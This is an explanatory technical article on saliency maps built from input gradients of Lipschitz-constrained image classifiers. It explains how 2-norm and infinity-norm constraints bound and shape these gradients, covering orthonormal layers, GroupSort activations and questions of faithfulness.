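# Input gradients of norm-constrained networks as saliency maps, and how the choice of norm changes them

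## Input gradients, saliency maps and networks with a limited slope

A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly small changes to each input pixel affect an image classifier's output. The simplest kind displays the gradient, which is the list of the output's derivatives with respect to the pixels. For most neural networks, this map looks like random noise. Some networks are built so that no layer can enlarge a change that passes through it, which limits the slope of the whole network. Their gradients often show recognisable shapes, such as the strokes of a handwritten digit. The limit depends on how the size of a change is measured (the norm), and the choice of norm affects how the map looks. A clear map may not show what the network has learned, and this is harder to establish.

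### From a classifier to a picture

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The *input gradient* is the vector of derivatives of a single logit, or of the difference between two logits, with respect to every pixel.

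Consider an image of three grey pixels with brightnesses $x = (1, 0.25, 1)$, and a linear classifier with two classes:

$$y_A = 2x_1 - 2x_2, \qquad y_B = -x_1 + 2x_2.$$

The logits are 1.5 and −0.5, so the prediction is A, with a lead of 2. The lead equals $3x_1 - 4x_2$, and its gradient is $(3, -4, 0)$. A saliency map shows each entry of the gradient at the position of its pixel. On a scale from blue through white to red, the first pixel is fairly red, the second is a stronger blue and the third is white. If the map shows only absolute values, it is a grey image in which the second pixel is brightest, the first is three quarters as bright and the third is black. The third pixel is as bright as any in the original image, but its gradient entry is zero because the classifier does not use it.

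A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, whereas a deep network has a different one for each. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the idea over by replacing the network, near a given image $I_0$, with its tangent:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. One backward pass through the network yields $w$. For colour images they kept, at each pixel, the largest absolute derivative among the colour channels. A large entry marks a pixel that needs to change very little to move the score a lot, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object.

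Some saliency maps show the *loss gradient* instead, which is the derivative of the training loss for a chosen target class with respect to every pixel. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability. In the three-pixel example, class A has probability 0.88. With A as the target, the loss gradient is $-(1-0.88)$ times $(3,-4,0)$, or about $(-0.36, 0.48, 0)$. With B as the target, it is 0.88 times $(3,-4,0)$, or about $(2.64, -3.52, 0)$. Both maps have the same pattern, but the map for A has reversed signs and is much fainter, because A's probability is already close to one and the loss cannot fall much further. With more than two classes, the loss gradient mixes the gradients of all the logits, weighted by the probabilities, so the pattern can also change with the target.

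### Why the gradients of ordinary networks look noisy

An *unconstrained network* is one trained in the usual way, with no limit on its slope. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noted that gradient maps of such networks highlight pixels that look randomly chosen, and that the maps at best roughly match the regions a person would pick out. They allowed that the maps might be accurate and the scattered pixels central to the classification, but there are other possible explanations.

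Saturation is one reason a gradient map can hide important features and make minor ones stand out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, even though the output depends only on $x$.

Smilkov and colleagues favoured a different explanation, that the derivatives fluctuate sharply under changes to the image too small to see. They moved one image a short way in a random direction and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the path. The first and last images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly, yet the derivatives changed a great deal. This is consistent with the activation most networks use, $\max(0,z)$, known as ReLU, whose slope jumps at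 zero. The network's derivatives can therefore jump too, and nothing in ordinary training makes them similar on both sides of a jump. Still, a plot for one pixel is only an illustration, and Smilkov and colleagues asked for further evidence.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients for many copies of an image, each with different random noise added. Integrated Gradients, by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradients along the straight line from a reference image (often a black one) to the image itself, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value. The resulting contributions add up to the change in the network's output between the two images.

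Neither method alters the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the SmoothGrad average, if it keeps the signs, is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network. The clearer map therefore describes the blurred function, not the original network that does the classifying. Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise to the training images sharpened the maps, and they suggested penalising large derivatives during training. Limiting the network's slope is a stricter version of that suggestion.

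### Norms, the Lipschitz constant and adversarial training

Three norms recur in this literature, and the vector $(3,-4,0)$ shows how they differ:

| Norm | Rule | Value for $(3,-4,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | add the absolute values | 7 |
| 2-norm (Euclidean length) | square root of the sum of squares | 5 |
| infinity-norm | take the largest absolute value | 4 |

An infinity-norm limit of 0.1 on changes to an image lets every pixel move by 0.1 at once. In a handwritten-digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, a change of 0.1 in every pixel has a 2-norm of 2.8, so a 2-norm limit of 0.1 is far tighter.

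The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, define it as the smallest $K$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs (written here for a single output). The value depends on the norm on the right-hand side. Take the lead of A over B in the three-pixel classifier. If the change has a 2-norm of 0.1, the most effective choice is $(0.06, -0.08, 0)$, which raises the lead by 0.5, so $K = 5$. If the change has an infinity-norm of 0.1, then $(0.1, -0.1, 0)$ raises it by 0.7, so $K = 7$. These are the 2-norm and the 1-norm of the gradient. A known constant also brings a guarantee. The lead was 2, so no change that moves each pixel by less than 2/7, about 0.29, can overturn the prediction.

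Anil and colleagues get such a cap from the architecture. If no layer can enlarge a change in its input, the whole network can't either, and multiplying the output by $K$ sets the cap to $K$. In a *2-norm-constrained network*, no layer can increase a vector's Euclidean length, and in an *infinity-norm-constrained network*, no layer can increase its largest coordinate in absolute value. In both, the cap holds for every possible input, including images unlike any in the training data.

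A cap on the slope does not by itself remove the fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues described. The absolute value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its slope still jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. So if norm-constrained networks have clearer maps, the cap alone does not explain why.

*Adversarial training* limits the slope more loosely. An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, often one that a person would not notice, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Each training step alters the images to raise the loss, using only changes whose norm is at most $\epsilon$, and then updates the weights on the altered images. Anil and colleagues describe the effect as an approximate penalty on the gradient, which makes the function Lipschitz locally, around the training data. Elsewhere the slope is unconstrained, and even near the data there is no proven bound, because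 the search for a harmful alteration may miss the worst one. Penalties on the derivatives themselves often work well in practice, but they also do not provably cap the slope.

### What a map can get wrong

A saliency map can be too faint to see, be visible but show nothing that a person would call relevant, or show something relevant that the network's output does not depend on. Researchers often don't distinguish between these failures, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

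*Visibility* depends on the size of the gradient's entries and on how the software turns them into colours. The colours can be adjusted without changing the network. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels tend to have far larger gradients than the rest. A colour scale stretched to fit those few can leave the map almost entirely black, and cutting off values at the 99th percentile was enough to fix this. The software can also either keep or discard the gradient's signs. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative has a consistent meaning there. Its meaning varies in photographs, because a bright ball on a dark background and a dark ball on a bright one would give opposite signs. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps for photographs by using absolute values.

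*Perceptual alignment* is the degree to which a map shows what a person would regard as the relevant object or change. A method can improve alignment without revealing anything more about the network. For example, some methods multiply the gradient by the image, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that an edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even if the gradient has no edge there.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a map shows what the output depends on, whether or not the map looks sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes the same distinction for language models, between how convincing an explanation is to people and how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and notes that an explanation can have one property without the other. A correctly computed gradient is exact for infinitesimal changes to the input, but those changes may not show what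 the prediction depends on, as in the flat function of Sundararajan and colleagues.

The obvious way to test a saliency map is to alter the pixels it marks as important and measure how the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered images may look unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop merely because the input is unusual. They could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the network from faults in the explanation method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

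A saliency map can be faithful to a classifier without looking sensible, as a well-known case shows. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses with excellent accuracy. It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local image features statistically. They made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the pixels instead of differentiating it. For certain horse images, the heat lay mostly on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had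 a copyright watermark, and the competition's organisers had overlooked this for years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut out the tag, which significantly weakened the horse prediction, and pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which changed the prediction from car to horse. The odd-looking heatmap was therefore faithful to the classifier. A map that neatly outlined the horse would have looked more convincing but misrepresented how the classifier made its prediction.

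They also tested a deep network on the same photographs. Its heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag left its prediction almost unchanged, so the sensible-looking map did reflect what the network used. The effect of removing the tag distinguishes the two classifiers, and nobody could have predicted that effect from the appearance of the maps. The deep network also used a shortcut for aeroplanes, relying partly on the padding added at the image borders to make the pictures square. Inspecting heatmaps by eye for all 20 classes had not revealed this, but an automated clustering of the maps did.

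In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) argue for the saliency maps of norm-constrained networks, but they also repeat the general warning that an explanation may make sense to people without reflecting the evidence behind the prediction. This warning applies equally to the result that this line of work starts from.

That result takes up a few lines near the end of the paper by Anil and colleagues, which is mostly about building Lipschitz networks without losing expressive power. They cite an earlier finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarially trained networks have interpretable gradients, and report that the same holds for Lipschitz networks "without using adversarial training". As evidence, they show loss gradients on handwritten digits from a standard network beside those from a 2-norm-constrained one. They do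 not define or measure interpretability, or alter any pixels to check whether the network's output depends on the shapes in the maps.

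## How a norm constraint limits the size of the gradient

In the three-pixel classifier, the two Lipschitz constants, 5 and 7, were the 2-norm and the 1-norm of the gradient. The same correspondence holds for any function, so a 2-norm constraint limits the gradient's Euclidean length, while an infinity-norm constraint limits the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

### From the Lipschitz constant to the gradient

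The 1-norm, the 2-norm and the infinity-norm belong to one family. For any $p \ge 1$, the $p$-norm of a vector is $\|v\|_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which approaches the largest absolute value as $p$ grows. Suppose $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ for changes measured in the $p$-norm. Moving from an image $x$ by a small amount $t$ in a direction $v$ gives

$$|f(x+tv)-f(x)| \le K\,t\,\|v\|_p .$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero turns the left side into the slope of $f$ along $v$, which is the inner product of $v$ with the gradient:

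$$|\nabla f(x)\cdot v| \le K\,\|v\|_p .$$

This holds for every direction, including the steepest one. Hölder's inequality states that $|g\cdot v| \le \|g\|_q\,\|v\|_p$ whenever $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and for every $g$ some $v$ makes the two sides equal. Inserting that $v$ for $g = \nabla f(x)$ gives

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|_q \le K .$$

The $q$-norm is the *dual norm* of the $p$-norm. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) writes the dual norm of a vector as its largest inner product with any vector whose $p$-norm is at most 1. The 2-norm is its own dual, and the dual of the infinity-norm is the 1-norm.

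The dual norms differ because the steepest direction depends on which norm limits the input change. Under a 2-norm limit, the steepest direction is along the gradient. An infinity-norm limit applies to each pixel separately, so the steepest change moves every pixel with a nonzero derivative by the full amount, and the slope is the sum of the absolute derivatives.

*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) proves that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on an open convex region equals the supremum of the gradient's dual norm over that region. The dual norm therefore gets arbitrarily close to the Lipschitz constant somewhere in the region, although it may be far below it at any particular image. The proof integrates the gradient along the straight line between two points. ReLU networks have kinks where no gradient exists, but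 these points have zero total volume, and the bound holds everywhere else.

The cap is higher for maps that show the difference between two logits. If a network's whole vector of logits is $K$-Lipschitz, with the same norm for inputs and outputs, each logit's gradient obeys the cap $K$. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the sum $a+b$ has a Lipschitz constant of $2^{1/q}$ in the $p$-norm, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and the difference $a-b$ has the same constant. The gradient of a logit difference can therefore reach $\sqrt{2}K$ in a 2-norm-constrained network and $2K$ in an infinity-norm-constrained one. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) derive a robustness guarantee with the same factor for such networks. An input change cannot alter the prediction if it is smaller than the top logit's lead over the runner-up divided by $2^{1/q}K$.

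The maximum size of the loss gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the target class. If $P$ is the probability of the target class, the dual norm of the loss gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}K(1-P)$ in the 2-norm case and $2K(1-P)$ in the infinity-norm case. At a target probability of 0.99, this bound is about a hundredth of its value at a probability near zero, however large the gradients of the individual logits are.

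### What the cap allows per pixel

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the gradient has the same absolute value $c$ at every pixel, its 2-norm is $\sqrt{784}\,c = 28c$ and its 1-norm is $784c$. A cap of $K$ on the 2-norm therefore limits $c$ to $K/28$, while the same cap on the 1-norm limits it to $K/784$. If the gradient is nonzero at only one pixel, both norms equal the absolute value of that entry, so both caps limit it to $K$.

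| Inputs sharing the gradient equally | Largest entry under a 2-norm constraint | Largest entry under an infinity-norm constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $K$ | $K$ |
| 100 | $K/10$ | $K/100$ |
| 784 (all of an MNIST image) | $K/28$ | $K/784$ |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) | about $K/388$ | $K/150{,}528$ |

When $m$ inputs share the gradient, the infinity-norm cap is tighter by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, which is modest for a few pixels and very large for a whole photograph.

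This comparison holds $K$ fixed, and the same $K$ does not mean the same strictness. For any vector with $n$ entries,

$$\|g\|_2 \le \|g\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2 .$$

An infinity-norm constraint with constant $K$ caps the gradient's 1-norm at $K$, and therefore its 2-norm too. A 2-norm constraint with the same constant guarantees only that the 1-norm is at most $28K$ on MNIST. Choosing a larger constant for the infinity-norm can offset this difference, as Anil and colleagues did. Their infinity-norm-constrained MNIST classifiers had $K = 1000$, which allows 1.28 per pixel when all gradient entries are equal in size. The 2-norm-constrained classifiers whose gradients they measured had $K = 10$, which allows 0.36. The raw size of the entries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $K$. Whatever the value of $K$, doubling the number of pixels that share the gradient equally halves the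 cap per pixel under the infinity-norm constraint, but divides it by only 1.41 under the 2-norm constraint.

The softmax temperature can also contribute to $K$. Many training recipes divide the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities. For the loss, this is the same as multiplying the network's Lipschitz constant by $1/\tau$, so a "1-Lipschitz" network with a temperature of 0.01 behaves like a 100-Lipschitz one. *LiST* (2026) makes this scale explicit and argues that fixing the constant at 1 often prevents a network from producing the large logit margins that robustness guarantees need.

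### Building the cap into each layer

Most layers of these classifiers multiply their input by a weight matrix, add a bias and apply an activation. Backpropagation works through the layers in reverse. It starts with the derivative of the output and multiplies it by the slopes of each activation and the transpose of each weight matrix. The vector at each stage is the *backward signal*, and the input gradient is the backward signal that reaches the image. A layer that cannot enlarge the $p$-norm of a change to its input also cannot enlarge the $q$-norm of the backward signal, so constraining every layer in this way limits the size of the gradient.

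For the 2-norm, the constraint requires the matrix's largest singular value to be at most 1. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. *Spectral normalization* enforces the constraint by dividing the matrix by its largest singular value. For example, singular values of 2, 1 and 0.2 become 1, 0.5 and 0.1. A backward signal along the last direction then keeps only a tenth of its length, and further layers can shrink it again. Under this method, all the singular values could in principle reach 1, but Anil and colleagues found that this rarely happens in practice.

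Spectral normalization can also leave the real Lipschitz constant slightly above the stated one. It usually estimates the largest singular value by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true value from below, as Brau and colleagues point out, so the divisor is too small if the iteration stops early.

*Björck orthonormalization*, which Anil and colleagues prefer, pushes all the singular values to 1. Its simplest form repeats the step

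$$A \leftarrow A\left(I + \tfrac12\,(I - A^{\top}A)\right),$$

which changes each singular value $s$ to $s(3 - s^2)/2$ and leaves the associated directions alone. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. One of 0.01 grows by only about half in each of the early rounds, so it needs many more. Scaling the matrix beforehand, so that no singular value exceeds 1, ensures that the procedure converges as long as none of them is zero. Anil and colleagues ran two or three rounds in each forward pass during training and 15 or more at the end. After training they could store the finished matrix, so the procedure adds no cost when the network classifies.

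Parseval networks, an earlier method, apply the same kind of step after each weight update, but typically with a coefficient of 0.0003 instead of ½. With that coefficient, 50 steps raise a singular value of 0.5 only to about 0.506. The training updates can therefore leave the matrices far from orthonormal, as Anil and colleagues saw in their MNIST experiments.

For the infinity-norm, the condition concerns the rows of the matrix. Each row produces one output, and the most that a change of 1 in every input can do to this output is to add up the absolute weights in the row. So the constraint is that every row has a 1-norm of at most 1. The backward direction gives the same condition. The transposed matrix turns a signal $g$ into $\sum_i g_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is the $i$-th row, and

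$$\Big\|\sum_i g_i r_i\Big\|_1 \le \sum_i |g_i|\,\|r_i\|_1 \le \|g\|_1 .$$

After every weight update, Anil and colleagues replace each row that exceeds the limit with the nearest row that meets it. They subtract the same amount from the absolute value of every weight in the row and set any negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the results add up to 1. For example, the row $(0.8, 0.5, 0.1)$, with a 1-norm of 1.4, becomes $(0.65, 0.35, 0)$. Setting small weights to zero affects which pixels can have a nonzero gradient.

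### Why ReLU loses gradient and sorting does not

ReLU meets both constraints because its slope is never above 1. In the backward pass, however, it multiplies each entry of the signal by 1 if the unit was active and by 0 if it was not. If the signal is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the second unit is inactive, the signal becomes $(0.6, 0)$ and its length drops from 1 to 0.6. The weight matrices are not allowed to enlarge the signal, so no other layer can make up the loss.

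The absolute value function is the simplest example of this limit on the gradient. An unconstrained network can compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with input weights $(1,-1)$ and output weights $(1,1)$. Both weight vectors have 2-norm $\sqrt2$, so a constraint that caps the 2-norm at 1 requires dividing each by $\sqrt2$. The network then computes $|x|/2$, which has half the permitted slope.

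*GroupSort* avoids the loss by sorting the units within small groups instead of switching them off. With groups of two, it is called *MaxMin* and puts the larger value of each pair first, so $(3,-1,2,5)$ becomes $(3,-1,5,2)$. In the backward pass, the activation only reorders the entries of the signal, which leaves every $p$-norm unchanged. In the example, the first layer turns $x$ into $(x/\sqrt2, -x/\sqrt2)$, MaxMin sorts this into $(|x|/\sqrt2, -|x|/\sqrt2)$, and the output weights $(1/\sqrt2, -1/\sqrt2)$ give exactly $|x|$.

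Anil and colleagues prove that the difficulty with ReLU extends to all activations that act on each unit separately, never decrease and have a slope of at most 1. They consider networks with such activations, a single output and weight matrices whose 2-norm is at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has a 2-norm of 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function (Theorem 1).

The proof works backward from the output. Let $w_i$ be the weights of the last layer and $d_i$, between 0 and 1, the slopes of the activations just before it. The backward signal has a squared length of $\sum_i w_i^2$ before it passes the activations and $\sum_i w_i^2 d_i^2$ afterwards. No later step can lengthen it and the gradient at the pixels has length 1, so both sums must equal 1. Subtracting them gives

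$$\sum_i w_i^2\,(1 - d_i^2) = 0 ,$$

which forces $d_i = 1$ wherever $w_i$ is not zero. Every unit that affects the output therefore has a slope of 1 almost everywhere and never bends. The last two layers then merge into a single linear layer, and repeating the argument merges all the others.

A companion result justifies pushing all the singular values to 1. If the gradient of a 2-norm-constrained network has length 1 almost everywhere, then each weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the network's function. Neither result implies that a good classifier must have a gradient of the maximum length, so experiments are needed to tell whether using ReLU hurts much in practice.

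Anil and colleagues tested the two ingredients together by training 1-Lipschitz networks to make the gap between their average outputs on real and generated MNIST digits as large as possible. The best possible function for this task has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, so a larger gap means that the network makes better use of the slope the constraint allows.

| Activation | Gap with spectral normalization | Gap with Björck orthonormalization |
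|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |

Changing only the activation helped about as much as changing only the weight constraint, and changing both more than doubled the gap. The best and worst combinations were the same on colour photographs from CIFAR-10, at 2.08 and 1.12.

The measurements closest to saliency maps come from ordinary digit classifiers. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU and GroupSort networks on MNIST with orthonormal weights and $K = 10$, then computed the singular values of each network's Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the ten logits. The singular values concentrated between about 9 and 10 with GroupSort and spread from about 4 to 8 with ReLU. For any image, the length of each logit's gradient must lie between the smallest and largest singular values. A GroupSort network's logit gradients therefore typically have nearly the same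 length for every digit and class, close to the maximum, while a ReLU network's can differ by a factor of two. If each gradient were spread equally over the 784 pixels, its magnitude at each pixel would be 0.32 to 0.36 with GroupSort and 0.14 to 0.29 with ReLU.

To reach even this slope, the ReLU networks had to behave more linearly. Without a constraint, almost no unit was active on more than 40% of the training images. With tighter constraints, more units stayed active, and in the most extreme case about a tenth of them were active on every image, so they did no nonlinear processing. Anil and colleagues were unsure how much this reduced what the networks could represent.

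A gradient can change direction abruptly while its norm stays the same. For example, the slope of $|x|$ jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero, but its absolute value is 1 on both sides. Gradient norm preservation therefore removes differences in norm between saliency maps, but it does not guarantee that nearby images have similar maps.

### Why only the 2-norm keeps the scale uniform

GroupSort preserves the 1-norm as well as the 2-norm, so the activation doesn't shrink the gradient in either kind of network. The difference between them comes from the weight matrices. A square matrix whose singular values all equal 1 rotates or reflects vectors, so it preserves the Euclidean length of every gradient passed back through it. Such matrices form a continuous range, and most of them mix all their inputs.

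Far fewer matrices preserve the 1-norm of every backward signal. A signal with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere maps to one row of the matrix, so each row must have a 1-norm of exactly 1. For any two rows $r$ and $s$, a signal with a 1 at both positions maps to $r+s$, and a signal with a 1 and a −1 there maps to $r-s$. Both signals have a 1-norm of 2, so $r+s$ and $r-s$ must too. If both rows had a nonzero weight on the same input, the weights would at least partly cancel in either the sum or the difference, and its 1-norm would be less than 2. The rows must therefore have disjoint supports, so each input feeds at most one unit. A square matrix that meets both conditions has exactly one nonzero entry, 1 or −1, in each row and column, so it can only reorder its inputs and flip their signs.

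Any useful layer mixes its inputs, and so it preserves the 1-norm of some signals and shrinks others. Consider

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows have a 1-norm of 1, the maximum the constraint allows. The backward signal $(1,0)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$ and keeps its 1-norm of 1. The signal $(0.5,0.5)$ becomes $(0.5, 0)$, because the contributions to the second input cancel, and its 1-norm falls by half. Multiplying the matrix by $\sqrt2$ makes it orthonormal, so it preserves the Euclidean length of both signals.

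The losses can be much larger in wide layers. In a layer of 1,024 units whose weights all have the same size and random signs, a backward signal concentrated on one unit keeps its whole 1-norm, while one spread evenly over all the units keeps only about 2.5% of it. Training does not leave the signs random, so this example illustrates how far apart the two cases can be but does not estimate the loss in a real classifier. It also shows why the gradient's 1-norm can vary between images and classes even if every row is at its limit, because a different image reorders the units and so changes how the signal cancels.

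The projection shrinks rows that are too large but does not lengthen those that are too small, and rows left below the limit cause a further loss. Latorre, Rolland and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks*, account for this loss in networks with one hidden layer. Instead of multiplying the norms of the layers, they add up the absolute products of the weights along every path from an input to an output. This bound is never looser than the product of the norms, and equals it only when all the rows of the first layer have equal 1-norms. It ignores the signs of the weights, so it still does not account for cancellation. For the matrix above with output weights $(0.5, 0.5)$, both bounds give 1, although the network's true Lipschitz constant is 0.5 with either ReLU or MaxMin.

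An orthonormal layer is certain to preserve the length of every signal sent backward through it only if it keeps or reduces the number of units. The classifier behind the 2-norm maps of Anil and colleagues had 1,024 units in each hidden layer, so its first weight matrix maps 784 pixels to 1,024 units. In the backward pass, the matrix maps signals with 1,024 entries to 784 and must shorten some of them. Judging by the singular values of 9 to 10 on MNIST, trained GroupSort networks seem to lose little in practice, but the constraint does not guarantee this.

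An infinity-norm constraint does not rule out a steady gradient. Anil and colleagues prove that infinity-norm-constrained networks with MaxMin can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely on a bounded region, including functions whose gradient has a 1-norm of 1 almost everywhere. They could not extend the proof to purely 2-norm-constrained networks, because stacking two permitted matrices can produce a singular value above 1. However, the layers of an infinity-norm-constrained network do not enforce a steady gradient, so training may produce a function without one. Anil and colleagues found the loss gradients of a 2-norm-constrained network easier to visualise than those of an infinity-norm-constrained one, and attributed this to the 2-norm network's "uniform gradient scale".

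### Later designs for each norm

Most research since 2019 has been on better ways to build orthonormal layers, especially for convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Brau and colleagues list a dozen constructions, including BCOP, SOC, Cayley and LOT. These differ in speed, memory use and how they turn free parameters into a permitted matrix, but all give the same bound on the gradient. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many of these layers in a software library, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses them in a network that labels every pixel of an image.

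Newer residual layers change how ReLU affects the gradient. A residual layer adds a correction to its input, and the version known as CPL scales that correction to keep the whole layer 1-Lipschitz. With a single hidden unit, the layer leaves the gradient unchanged when the unit is inactive and reflects it when the unit is active. Both operations preserve the gradient's length, so ReLU no longer removes any of it. With many hidden units, the gradient can still shrink. Theorem 1 does not cover such layers, and Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function.

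*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extends exact preservation to far larger networks. It keeps square matrices orthonormal by restricting training updates to the set of such matrices, with a periodic correction for rounding errors. It replaces convolutions with a one-position shift of some channels, because the paper proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves the 2-norm of every input only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The activation takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels. It acts on each unit separately but is not monotonic, so it too falls outside Theorem 1. In the backward pass, it only flips signs. The gradient's Euclidean length therefore stays constant within these blocks, up to numerical error.

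A version with two billion parameters correctly classified 57.0% of images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and was provably robust on 41.2% at a 2-norm radius of 36/255. Norm preservation is therefore no longer limited to small digit classifiers, although accuracy on photographs remains modest. The method also has no direct counterpart for transformers. Brau and colleagues note that the standard attention layer has unbounded derivatives, so a network that contains this layer has no finite $K$ unless its designers replace the layer.

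*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that no infinity-norm-constrained network with activations that act on each unit separately, such as ReLU, can approximate the maximum of $d$ inputs between 0 and 1 with a worst-case error below $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2d}$. For 784 inputs, the worst-case error is therefore at least 0.499, while always outputting ½ gives 0.5.

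A simple example suggests why. Suppose a network must detect whether any one of $d$ pixels is on. A linear unit under the 1-norm cap can give each pixel a weight of only $1/d$, so a single bright pixel barely changes its output. The maximum of the pixels has a slope of 1 with respect to the brightest pixel and 0 with respect to the rest. MaxMin networks can compute this maximum by repeatedly comparing pairs, but Zhang and colleagues prove that for some Boolean functions of $d$ inputs the depth must grow in proportion to $d$.

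An alternative is a neuron that outputs the infinity-norm distance between its input and a stored vector. Its gradient has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, at the input that differs most from its stored value, so the gradient's 1-norm is always 1. Zhang and colleagues show that two layers of these neurons can represent any Boolean function. Their SortNet design generalises the neurons by sorting the inputs and giving geometrically decreasing weights to successive ranks. Each neuron's gradient then has the largest 1-norm the constraint allows, but contributions from different neurons can still cancel at the same input, so the gradient of the complete network has no guaranteed scale. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) still builds on the distance neuron, which dates from 2021. The constructions that Brau and colleagues tabulate in 2026 are all for the 2-norm.

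## Why 2-norm maps are easier to see than infinity-norm maps

Anil and colleagues mention the 2-norm network's "uniform gradient scale" in one sentence of the appendix, where they also report similar results with an infinity-norm constraint. They published no infinity-norm map. Their remark is about how easily a person can see the maps, so it depends on how the maps are displayed as well as on the gradient. The two networks also differed in more than the norm.

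### The published maps

The published maps come from two MNIST classifiers, a standard one and a fully connected 2-norm-constrained one with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Anil and colleagues picked a random test image from each of several classes (0 to 4 according to the caption, 1 to 4 according to the appendix). For each image, they computed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with each of the ten digits as the target, which gives ten maps per image and 40 or 50 per network.

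Red marks positive entries, where a brighter pixel would raise the loss and make the target less probable. If the image shows a 3 and the target is 8, a person would expect the map to have negative entries on the left, where extra strokes would close the loops of the 3.

Anil and colleagues do not state which value of $K$ or which activation they used for these maps, or whether all the maps share one colour scale. The instructions for *LNets*, a public copy of their code, include commands for the robustness experiments but none for drawing the maps.

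### Two meanings of a uniform scale

A uniform gradient scale could mean that the gradient has a similar length for every image and target. Under that reading, an infinity-norm-constrained network would produce some strong maps and some faint ones. The faint maps would almost disappear on a shared colour scale, but would be visible if each map had its own scale.

It could also mean that the entries within a single 2-norm map have similar sizes. In that case, each infinity-norm map would have a few dominant pixels, and the rest would look pale. Giving each map its own scale would not help, because the scale would still have to cover the largest entry.

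The paper's theory better supports the reading that gradients have similar lengths across maps, because orthonormal layers and GroupSort preserve the gradient's length but do not control how the gradient is distributed over the pixels. An infinity-norm constraint may still concentrate the gradient on fewer pixels, which would support the other reading, that the maps differ in how the gradient is spread within each one.

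Anil and colleagues don't report how they scaled the maps for display, and the meaning of their remark depends on it. If they scaled each map separately, differences in length between maps could not have affected what they saw, so only differences within a map could explain the remark. If they used a shared scale, either meaning is possible.

### From a gradient to colours

Researchers usually have to decide how to handle a gradient's signs, colour channels, extreme values and overall scale before displaying it as an image.

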